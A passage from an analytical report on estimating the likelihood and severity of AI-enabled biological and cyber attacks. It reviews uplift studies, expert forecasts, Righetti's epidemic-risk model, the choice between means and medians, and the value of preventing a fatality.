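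Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the studies available at the end of 2024 and concluded that they didn't support the popular concern about AI-enabled biological attacks. Among the studies that compared models with the internet, a RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported minor uplift from Claude 3, but without enough detail to judge its significance. Peppin and colleagues also argued that getting information is only an early stage of an attack. The attacker then needs materials, specialist skills and a well-equipped laboratory, and some estimates suggest that only 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They recommended studying the whole chain of steps instead of testing models' knowledge.

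Evidence now contradicts the claim that AI models add nothing to what the internet provides. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI models consistently outperformed those with only the internet. They also beat trained experts on several benchmarks, according to Scale AI, which helped to run the study. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical review of the study, objects that the headline figure of a fourfold improvement reflects a rise in accuracy from about 5% to 17%, which is still low. The objection to the headline is fair, but a gain of 12 percentage points is hard to reconcile with no uplift.

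The argument from practical skill is partly right. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) objects that sceptics lump together skills of very different difficulty. Beginners can learn routine techniques within weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. Jia, Bostock and Mak work at SecureBio, which campaigns on these risks, but the trial gives their objection some support. More than half the participants with only the internet succeeded at one task that the researchers had expected to be difficult because it required tacit knowledge. But only about 6% of all participants completed the core sequence, so the skills were evidently harder to combine than to learn one by one.

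Automation may eventually reduce the need for these skills. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents plan experiments and operate the equipment. But people built the lab, kept it stocked and dealt with several breakdowns, and the paper that introduced the lab doesn't show that a novice could use it for dangerous work.

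Sceptics' arguments are strongest on materials and intent, which none of the newer studies tested. But sceptics usually conclude more from these barriers than they support. The barriers keep the overall chance of harm low, but they don't reduce the factor by which a model raises it. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of making a workable plan, a 10% chance of obtaining what it needs and a 10% chance of doing the laboratory work. Its chance of succeeding at all three is 0.2%. A model that raises the first figure to 80% raises the overall chance to 0.8%, a fourfold increase. The real increase would probably be smaller, because people who can plan only with a model's help are more likely to get stuck later. Something like this may have happened in the trial, where the model group got further through the steps but didn't finish more often.

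The trial also provides little evidence about experienced people. A trained scientist with a laboratory already has much of what a beginner lacks, so the same advice could make more difference for them. METR notes that studies of expert teams will be substantially harder to design and run, and recommends starting pilots now.

Nobody has shown that AI can enable a beginner to make a biological weapon, but current evidence doesn't rule out that 2026 models provide substantial help. Anterola and colleagues found the biological evidence too thin to support a numerical risk limit. An assessor should record the feasibility of such a scenario as unresolved and use a range of values for AI's contribution when estimating likelihood.

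### Dating and renewing a finding

The result from AISI's hardest range prompted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to warn, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that AI progress has changed the risk calculation for every organisation. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. Assessors can plan for this by giving each finding an expiry date.

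**A finding that AI does not make a harm feasible should expire six months after testing ended, or as soon as a new model overcomes the suspected cause of the failure, whichever comes first.**

The six-month period should run from the end of testing because publication can take a long time. Active Site's trial ended on 22 August 2025 and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, so its result would have had four days left when it appeared. Six months is a judgement, but it matches Righetti's proposal to run a large trial about twice a year and use cheaper tests for the models released in between. Cyber findings need renewing with every major model. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year, and the models it tested next exceeded that trend.

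To apply the second half of the rule, the assessor has to write down why the model or its users failed. The record should also name the models and versions, the type of user, the safeguards in place and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. With this record, a quick check can often replace an expensive one. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, but asking each new model the same planning questions would take very little time. Once a model answers them reliably, the trial's result no longer applies.

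Once a finding expires, feasibility is unknown, so the assessor should neither keep citing the old result nor assume the opposite. Positive findings last longer, because a model's successors rarely lose an ability it has shown. They still need rechecking when defences change, for example after hospitals replace the software that the model exploited.

This schedule assumes that a developer can still respond if a later trial reveals a problem. METR points out that waiting months between trials may be tolerable for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards later. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't tighten them after release, so it needs a current finding on the day of release.

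## Estimating how likely an unprecedented attack is

A feasible attack may still be very unlikely, because someone has to want to carry it out, try, and succeed. If nobody has ever done it, assessors can start from that fact and then look for similar events that have happened. They can also split the attack into parts that are easier to estimate, and ask experts about the parts that lack data.

### What a record of zero events implies

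Surgeons face a smaller version of this problem when a new operation has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, as long as *n* is above 30. After 300 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 1%.

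The rule comes from asking how high the probability per trial, *p*, could be before seeing no events in *n* trials would be surprising. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

Suppose no terrorist has caused an epidemic in the past 50 years. Treating each year as a trial gives an upper limit of 3/50, or 6% a year. This rules out a yearly chance of 20%, but it can't distinguish 1% from 0.01%. Lowering the limit to 0.15% would take 2,000 years without an attack.

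The rule also assumes the trials are alike, but most of those 50 years passed before anyone could ask an AI model for help. Counting only the years with capable models leaves a handful of trials, far too few for the rule to work. A clean record therefore helps put an upper limit on estimates of the baseline risk but provides almost no information about how much AI adds to it.

Another mistake is to use the upper limit as the estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such caution can backfire when the figure is used to make a decision. A funder who enters 6% for every attack that has never happened will overspend on the least likely ones. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when assessors combine several such limits, as they would for an attack with several steps.

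The alternative is to start with a prior, a probability distribution representing what the assessor knew before looking at the record, and update it with that record. With no events to count, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. After the same 50 years without an attack, two standard priors, both meant to be neutral, give average estimates of 1.9% and 1.0% a year. Winkler and colleagues recommend building the prior from everything else the assessor knows, such as how many people could carry out the attack and how often people attempt similar ones.

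### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past events similar enough to a new one to suggest how often it will happen. The choice of class usually affects the answer more than any later calculation. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) cites figures for two classes that might apply to an epidemic started by a terrorist. Biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, or about one every five years. A natural epidemic kills about 300,000 people on average, so raising the yearly chance of one by half a percentage point would add 1,500 expected deaths a year. Neither class fully matches the scenario, because the terrorist attacks were deliberate but never caused an epidemic, and the natural epidemics had no attacker.

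One solution is to use each reference class only for the part of the scenario it resembles. Righetti used natural epidemics to estimate the number of deaths, and past terrorist plots to estimate how long attackers keep trying before they give up. As a check, Righetti compared the plots with how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The resulting rule of thumb is that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles. If that is right, most people who start an attack would finish only if AI made it much quicker, not just possible.

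For the hospital scenario, the obvious reference class is ransomware attacks on hospitals, in which criminals lock up computer systems and demand payment. These would show how often intruders get in. But the criminals want money, so counting their attacks would greatly overstate how often someone tries to kill 50 people. The criminals may also be more skilled than the group in the scenario. A reference class is least reliable on whatever makes the scenario new, which here is the use of a capable model by people who couldn't previously have attempted the attack.

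### Splitting the attack into parts

Even if an attack has never happened, there may be evidence about its parts. Assessors usually estimate how many people could attempt it, what share of them would, and how often they would succeed, then multiply these figures. Righetti's model does this for "lone wolf" epidemic terrorism, in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, release a virus that kills more than 10,000 people.

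The model compares the present with a hypothetical future in which AI passes two tests. In the first, a controlled trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a virus in a laboratory. In the second, AI helps graduates write an attack plan that expert judges rate as satisfactory. Active Site's trial found no such increase with AI models from mid-2025, so the results for this future depend on something nobody has yet shown. They also assume that developers add no further safeguards.

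The table gives Righetti's central values. Where AI changes a value, the second figure is the one with AI.

| Factor | People with PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with the education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who could also manage it in the real world | 67% | 33% | 33% |
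| Number per million of those who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

(Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the model defines this factor as a success rate, which also fits the results better.)

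Multiplying the first three rows for PhDs gives about 20,000 people who could carry out the attack. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, there would be 0.006 attacks a year. Graduates add 0.002 and everyone else 0.0007, for a total of just under 0.009, or about one attack every 115 years. One in five attacks becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.17%. The same calculation for the scenario with AI gives 1.4%.

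The multiplication shows which assumptions matter. PhDs account for about 70% of the attacks now, but graduates account for nearly two thirds of them in the AI scenario, because there are many more graduates than PhDs for AI to help. Nearly half of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that twice as many graduates and other people would try if AI improved their chances. That assumption is plausible, but no laboratory trial could test it.

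The effects of changes to different factors also multiply. Righetti found that expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rate rose to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the number of graduates who attempt an attack rose, to one per million. If both rose, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year. An assessor who estimates AI's effect on skill but not on motivation could therefore miss most of the risk.

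Decomposition can also mislead because each extra step makes the product smaller, while the estimate omits any route that nobody listed. Righetti deliberately excluded larger groups, states and other kinds of biological weapon, so these figures apply to one narrow scenario, not to biological misuse as a whole.

### Which average to use

Righetti's headline figures are the median results of 100,000 simulations, not the product of the factors' central values. Each simulation draws a value for every factor from its range of plausible values.

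| | Central values multiplied | Median of the simulations | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.17% | 0.15% | 0.02% to 1.4% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, with AI | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Deaths per year, baseline | 4,300 | 2,000 | 146 to 35,000 |
| Deaths per year, with AI | 34,000 | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year based on the medians, or about 30,000 based on the multiplied values. Righetti values the 12,000 deaths at roughly $100 billion.

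Multiplying the medians of independent factors generally doesn't give the median of their product. Suppose a risk is the product of two independent factors, each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 12. Both medians are 2, so the product of the medians is 4. But the nine possible products are 1, 2, 2, 4, 12, 12, 24, 24 and 144, and their median is 12. Multiplying the means of independent factors does give the mean of their product. Here, each factor has a mean of 5, and the nine products have a mean of 25.

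In Righetti's model, the gap in deaths comes mainly from mixing means and medians. The range for deaths in an epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million, and Righetti uses a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values. Its median is 1 million and its mean is about 2.7 million, so the table's 2.5 million is close to the mean. Replacing it with 1 million lowers the multiplied totals to about 1,700 and 14,000, very near the simulated medians.

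A decision about mitigation should use the expected (mean) annual loss because, unlike the median, it accounts for how bad unlikely disasters would be. Righetti calls the simulated medians "expected deaths", but they understate the expected loss. If the simulated results are themselves roughly lognormal, the reported intervals imply means of about 8,000 deaths a year at present and 58,000 with AI. AI would then add around 50,000 expected deaths a year, about four times the headline figure.

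About half of each mean would come from the worst 5% of the simulations, where there is the least evidence. A funder should therefore base the calculation on the mean but also look at the median and the interval to see how much the case depends on the extremes.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower than Righetti's. They thought AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.1% (interval 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%). Their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, half the increase Righetti estimated. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, so their estimates were not independent. For some factors, the ranges that individual reviewers gave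 did not overlap. Uncertainty also grew along the model's chain of estimates, from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to about a thousand for expected deaths.

### Linking the estimate to test scores

Righetti estimated the risk for only two levels of AI ability, the one described above and a more advanced one at which AI also helps to find more dangerous viruses. The second raises the median to about 52,000 deaths a year. An AI system at any other level would need a new estimate. Murray and colleagues designed their risk-modelling method to avoid this, by asking experts in advance how the risk would change with a model's test scores. It has six steps:

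1. Choose a representative set of scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Build a model of each, with the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of getting through every step, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate the baseline value of each quantity.
4. Choose indicators of AI's ability, such as scores on particular benchmarks.
5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if a model reached a given score.
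6. Combine the answers by simulation to get a range for the total risk.

In the fifth step, experts give a best estimate with a range around it, discuss their disagreements, and estimate again. When a new model comes out, the assessor can look up its score instead of reconvening the experts.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, using the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The estimate rose much further for a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks. The increases came from more attacks in some scenarios and from a higher chance of success or greater damage in others. AI didn't consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, which is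 a reason not to fill in the "actor" field of a scenario by habit.

These results depend heavily on an experimental use of language models. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. For the scenario that both assessed, the language models gave similar probabilities to the humans but often much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. Their estimates also had less uncertainty. The study's estimates of total risk may therefore be too low, and their ranges too narrow.

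Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The numbers also describe the AI systems of 2025, which were much weaker than those that solved AISI's hardest cyber range. The method assumes that a benchmark score predicts how much an AI model helps an attacker, which did not hold for biology in Active Site's trial. An advantage of the method in cyber is that its estimates can be checked against actual losses. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and losses stay flat, its builders will know within a year or two that they need to revise it.

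### What experts' estimates are worth

Both models rely on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability judgements. In the common Delphi version, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Anonymity keeps the most senior person from dominating the result, and the exchange clears up disagreements that are only about definitions.

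*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such exercise on AI risk. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in up to three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts with relevant knowledge judged how severe the harm would be by 2030. On average, they gave a 21% chance of catastrophe from the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks if companies and governments took no further measures, and a 12% chance with practical, cost-effective measures. Catastrophe meant harm such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

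A 21% chance over five years is roughly 4.6% a year, about 30 times Righetti's baseline. Differences in definition probably explain most of that gap. The category covers everything from a state's autonomous weapons to a lone hacker, and the financial threshold isn't very high for cyberattacks, since Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The 21% is therefore not a useful estimate for any single scenario.

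The survey format may also have pushed the answers up. Participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, so anyone who used whole numbers could not choose a probability between zero and 1%. Even with mitigations, all 24 risks were given at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that their panelists were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for far larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths. The drop from 21% to 12% shows that experts think mitigation would help, but it can't be used to estimate the value of any particular measure because each expert imagined a different set.

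Forecasts of this kind can rarely be checked against results, but Active Site's trial made that possible. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's result. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI models would complete the core tasks, and 5.2% did. The median forecast for novices with only the internet was 12%, and 6.6% did. The superforecasters came closest, predicting 16% with AI and 8% without. The virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%, perhaps because people who have mastered a skill forget how hard it was to learn. The groups were small and this was a single trial, so it is only modest evidence for preferring forecasters to specialists.

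The same people also estimated the chance that humans would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, after learning the trial's result, 65 of them answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That is a small revision after such a large error, but it may be reasonable, because the trial tested only one of the many steps in an attack. The forecasters treated it that way throughout. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of the outbreak risk only roughly doubled, to 0.7%. Their estimates also moved closer together in the second survey, perhaps because they had learned something, or perhaps only because they had seen one another's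 answers.

An assessor can copy the most useful part of this design by asking experts to forecast something that will be settled within months, alongside the question that won't be. The group here overestimated a measurable effect by a factor of five, so the forecasters who came closest deserve more weight. The 15 most accurate lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.18% to 0.10%, about half the figure for the whole group.

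### Attackers who adapt

Security analysts often calculate risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, meaning the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the damage it does. The models above follow the same pattern. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argues that this formula can misdirect counterterrorism spending. An attacker may choose a target because it is poorly defended, so the three factors depend on one another. Multiplying them as if they were independent can put priorities in the wrong order.

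Suppose attackers make eight attempts a year on hospitals and two on water companies. If 10% of attempts on each target succeed and each success costs £10 million, the expected loss is £10 million a year. Better security at the hospitals would cut the success rate there to 1%, which would appear to prevent £7.2 million of loss a year. A filter on the AI model that the attackers use would halve their success rate everywhere and prevent £5 million, so securing the hospitals looks like the better choice. But if the attackers respond by making all ten attempts on water companies, the expected loss is still £10 million, so the hospitals' new security has prevented no loss overall. The filter would still prevent £5 million, unless the attackers can switch to another model.

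Cox's remedy, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, is for the defender to predict the attacker's best response to each possible measure, then choose the measure that works best given the predicted response. Other analysts defend the traditional methods. Rios and Rios Insua attribute the dispute to disagreement over whether analysts can model terrorists' actions much like random accidents. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that treating risk as *a function of* threat, vulnerability and consequence is a suitable framework. Unlike simple multiplication, that wording allows for the factors to affect one another.

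Cox is right about the multiplication, but assuming that attackers adapt perfectly can be just as misleading. An amateur who has spent months learning about hospital networks may give up rather than start again with water companies. In the example, the security measure is worth between nothing and £7.2 million a year, depending on how many attackers switch. An assessor can keep the three factors as long as they re-estimate how many attacks there would be, and against which targets, under each proposed measure.

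### The chance that the estimate itself is wrong

Multiplying many small probabilities can give an extremely low figure, such as one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of the catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the argument's being sound. The full probability is then:

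**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives one in a million for the second half of the formula, so the real probability is about a thousand times the reported one. The total can't be lower than this second half, however low the report's own figure is.

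Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. A flaw can lie in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out an important reaction. The mislabelled row in Righetti's table is a harmless slip in presentation.

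In estimates of AI misuse, the most likely flaw is that the assessor has missed a way to carry out the attack. Suppose an assessor multiplies the probabilities of the steps in the hospital attack and gets a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million. If there is a 5% chance that they have overlooked an easier method, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack in that case, the overall probability is at least 1 in 20,000. Allowing for error changes larger estimates much less, proportionally. If Righetti's 0.15% had a 5% chance of being seriously wrong, and the probability in that case were 1%, the combined figure would be 0.19%.

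Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flawed argument could just as easily overestimate a risk as underestimate it, but when an estimate is already close to zero, nearly any alternative is higher. They also argue that the formula doesn't rule out every action that nobody can prove safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions can lower the floor on the estimate, because it reduces the chance that both are wrong. This is a good reason to have a separate team estimate the risk by a different method.

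The harder problem is that nobody knows what probability of catastrophe to enter if the argument fails, so a motivated assessor could choose whatever number gives the desired result. The formula also sets a minimum for the risk but not for the benefit of a mitigation, since a filter designed for the known method may not stop one that nobody thought of. The formula is a good reason to distrust an estimate of one in a billion, but it supports general measures, such as hospital backups, more than measures aimed at a single route.

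### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They were discussing human extinction or something comparably bad, but their objection applies to any attack that has never happened. Forecasters can't build a track record on such events, and a single outcome can rarely show that a forecast was wrong. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years, a forecast that would have been equally defensible whether or not an attack followed.

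*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that decision-makers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Refusing to estimate a probability doesn't avoid the decision when doing nothing is one of the options. A developer that releases a model without a safeguard because the risk is "unknown" has acted as though the risk were too low to justify one.

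A decision-maker therefore needs some estimate, but not every estimate is good enough for every purpose. Righetti's interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, so the top is more than 80 times the bottom. If a mitigation would be worth its cost even at 0.15%, the funder can go ahead without knowing the true figure. If it would be worthwhile only above 5%, the estimate can't justify it, and quoting the median to one decimal place would hide the uncertainty.

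## Estimating how bad the harm would be and putting a value on it

Expected annual loss also depends on the average loss when an attack happens. If nobody has ever carried out the attack, assessors must estimate that average from hypothetical outcomes. A single figure such as "50 deaths" doesn't show how much those outcomes vary, and it leaves out every harm except death. The table uses invented figures to describe three possible outcomes of the hospital attack.

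| Outcome | Share of attacks | Deaths | Serious injuries | Other costs | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital loses its systems | 90% | 10 | 60 | £20 million | Days |
| A group of hospitals loses them | 9% | 100 | 500 | £300 million | Weeks |
| The attack spreads across the country | 1% | 5,000 | 20,000 | £10 billion | Months |

The assessor should also note which harms are irreversible. A hospital can reschedule operations and rebuild its computers, but it can't make stolen medical records private again. A developer that underestimates a harm can tighten its safeguards afterward to protect other people, but it can pay to repair the existing damage only if the harm is reversible.

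### Why the typical case understates the loss

Most of the attacks in the table kill 10 people, but the average death toll is 68 (0.9 × 10 + 0.09 × 100 + 0.01 × 5,000). The worst 1% of attacks account for 50 of those 68 deaths. This is common when death tolls are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a given toll falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the toll grows.

Even a fairly long record of such attacks could be misleading. Twenty attacks would have an 82% chance of including no nationwide attack, and the average death toll would then probably be near 18. More research would help most on the share of attacks that are nationwide. Raising that share in the table from 1% to 2% raises the average from 68 to about 118, while doubling the deaths in the most common outcome raises it only to 77.

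Most of the expected loss from computer attacks can come from a few very bad years. The US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes 10,000 simulations of a self-spreading ransomware attack, applied to the policies of 61 insurers. The average loss was $239 million a year, but the 1-in-50-year loss, the level that only 2% of simulated years exceed, was zero. The 1-in-100-year loss was $3.3 billion and the 1-in-1,000-year loss was $49 billion. All of the losses therefore fell in at most 2% of the years, and those years must have averaged at least about $12 billion each. An insurer that planned for a typical year, or even for the worst year in a typical decade, would set aside nothing for these attacks.

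### The value of preventing a fatality

To combine deaths with other harms, an assessor needs to express them all in money. Governments do this with the value of preventing a fatality, which they derive from people's choices about small risks. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of preventing a fatality is £2 million. This figure measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk, so using it doesn't require deciding what a particular person's life is worth.

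Economists estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death by asking them or by observing their choices. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) mentions job choices and consumer purchases as decisions in which safety is a significant factor. If an additional $1,420 a year is the least workers will accept for an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death, their choice implies a value of $14.2 million per death prevented.

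The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has been adjusted since for prices and real incomes. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses a much lower figure. Its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000. About £1.7 million of this is the human cost, and the rest is financial, such as lost output and medical care. The employer bears an average of £111,200, about a twentieth of the total, so a company that counts only its own losses will greatly undervalue safety.

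The value placed on each death can matter as much as the estimated number of deaths. Righetti valued the 12,000 yearly deaths that AI might add at roughly $100 billion. The same deaths come to $170 billion at the American value and £27 billion at the British one. The deaths would happen all over the world, so neither country's value is obviously right. Richer people will pay more for safety, so using a separate value for each country would make a poor person's death count for less. It seems better to choose one value for everyone and show how the result changes with a different one. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the US consumer safety agency took a similar approach to age in February 2026, when it returned to a single value for all ages after a 2024 policy of counting children's lives at twice the adult rate.

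HSE also puts a value of £45,600 on an injury that causes seven or more days' absence from work. With these figures, the three hospital outcomes cost about £45 million, £549 million and £22 billion, and the average is £313 million. The injury value may well be too low, since it is meant for ordinary workplace accidents, but a patient whose ventilator fails could suffer brain damage. HSE tells users to check whether its categories fit the injuries they are assessing.

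The method breaks down when a large share of a population could die. Someone who would pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death may not have the £2 million that the same rate implies they would pay to avoid certain death. People also answer such questions assuming that their family, their employer and the health service will still exist next year. An attack that killed a tenth of the UK's population would cost nearly £16 trillion at HSE's figure, about five times what the country produces in a year. Even that leaves out the collapse of services that depended on the dead and the effects on later generations. For losses on this scale, the monetary figure is at best a minimum, and the assessor should report the number of deaths separately. Losses with no clear upper limit need a different kind of decision rule.

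### One large accident or many small ones

Safety engineers show the range of outcomes with a frequency-number curve, which plots how often events kill at least *N* people. Suppose the hospital attack happens once in 100 years on average. Every outcome in the table kills at least 10 people, so the curve begins at 1 in 100 a year. One attack in ten kills at least 100 people, so the frequency at that point is 1 in 1,000 a year. For at least 5,000 deaths, it is 1 in 10,000 a year. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales so that common events and rare catastrophes fit on the same chart.

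The curve also contains the average. If *F(N)* is the yearly frequency of events with at least *N* deaths, then:

**Expected deaths per year = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …**

For the hospital attack, the first 10 terms are 1/100 each, the next 90 are 1/1,000 and the last 4,900 are 1/10,000. They add up to 0.68 deaths a year, which matches 68 deaths once a century.

London Reconnections' *Transport vs other catastrophic risks* describes curves based on British rail, road and air accidents from 1967 to 2001. An unprecedented attack has no such record, so its curve can only show the results of a risk model. People can also draw a limit on the same diagram. If the limit allows events with ten times as many deaths only when they are ten times rarer, it gives each death roughly the same weight, whatever the size of the event. A steeper limit, such as one that requires those events to be a hundred times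 rarer, is stricter on large accidents. Risktec's *Societal risk criteria* notes that a steep limit favours designs less likely to cause large accidents.

People disagree about whether large accidents deserve this extra weight. *Catastrophe aversion* (Treich and Rheinberger, 2016) compares one major accident with many small accidents that each kill one person and together kill the same number. A common view is that the major accident is worse. *Societal fatality risk levels*, a university teaching page, explains that people accept individual deaths as a fact of life, while many deaths at once are more newsworthy and cause more concern.

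*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed studies of people's attitudes to social risks and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. The paper defines catastrophe aversion as preferring a narrower spread of losses when the average stays the same. For example, a catastrophe-averse person would rather lose 100 lives for certain than face a 1 in 10 chance of losing 1,000. Many people might choose the gamble, perhaps because it offers a 90% chance that nobody dies.

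Some analysts account for aversion to large accidents by counting an accident with *N* deaths as *N* raised to some power above one. Even a power of 1.2 makes one accident with 1,000 deaths count as much as about 4,000 accidents with one death each, and it is hard to see what would justify 1.2 over 1.1 or 1.5.

It is better to count each death equally and estimate the extra effects of a large event directly. A thousand casualties in one city would overwhelm its hospitals, so more of the injured would die, and the death toll should include those deaths. A successful attack would also show imitators that the method works, so the estimate of how often later attacks happen should account for this. An assessor who includes these effects and also raises the death toll to a power to give large events more weight will count some of the harm twice.

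### Pricing attacks that have never happened

Insurers face the same lack of precedent with terrorism. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US government set up a programme to share extreme terrorism losses with them. Each year, the Treasury publishes a detailed hypothetical attack and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate what they would owe under their current policies. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) reports that at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond.

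The 2025 exercise described an attack in Newark, New Jersey, and the answers added up to about $1.5 billion. The 2026 scenario combined a physical attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Insured losses came to about $14.6 billion, nearly nine tenths of it from the cyberattack. Someone picturing this scenario would probably think first of the physical attack and overlook the larger losses from the cyberattack.

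Carpenter and colleagues proposed in August 2026 that the US government run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. The terrorism programme costs only $4–7 million a year, and they argue that writing out a catastrophe in detail prompts people to think of countermeasures, even if the loss estimates are rough. They also expect underwriters to play down the least plausible disasters, which would calm exaggerated fears. Carpenter had set out the theory with other co-authors in *Dark Speculation*, which models total losses over a period as a sum of random sizes:

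**X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N**

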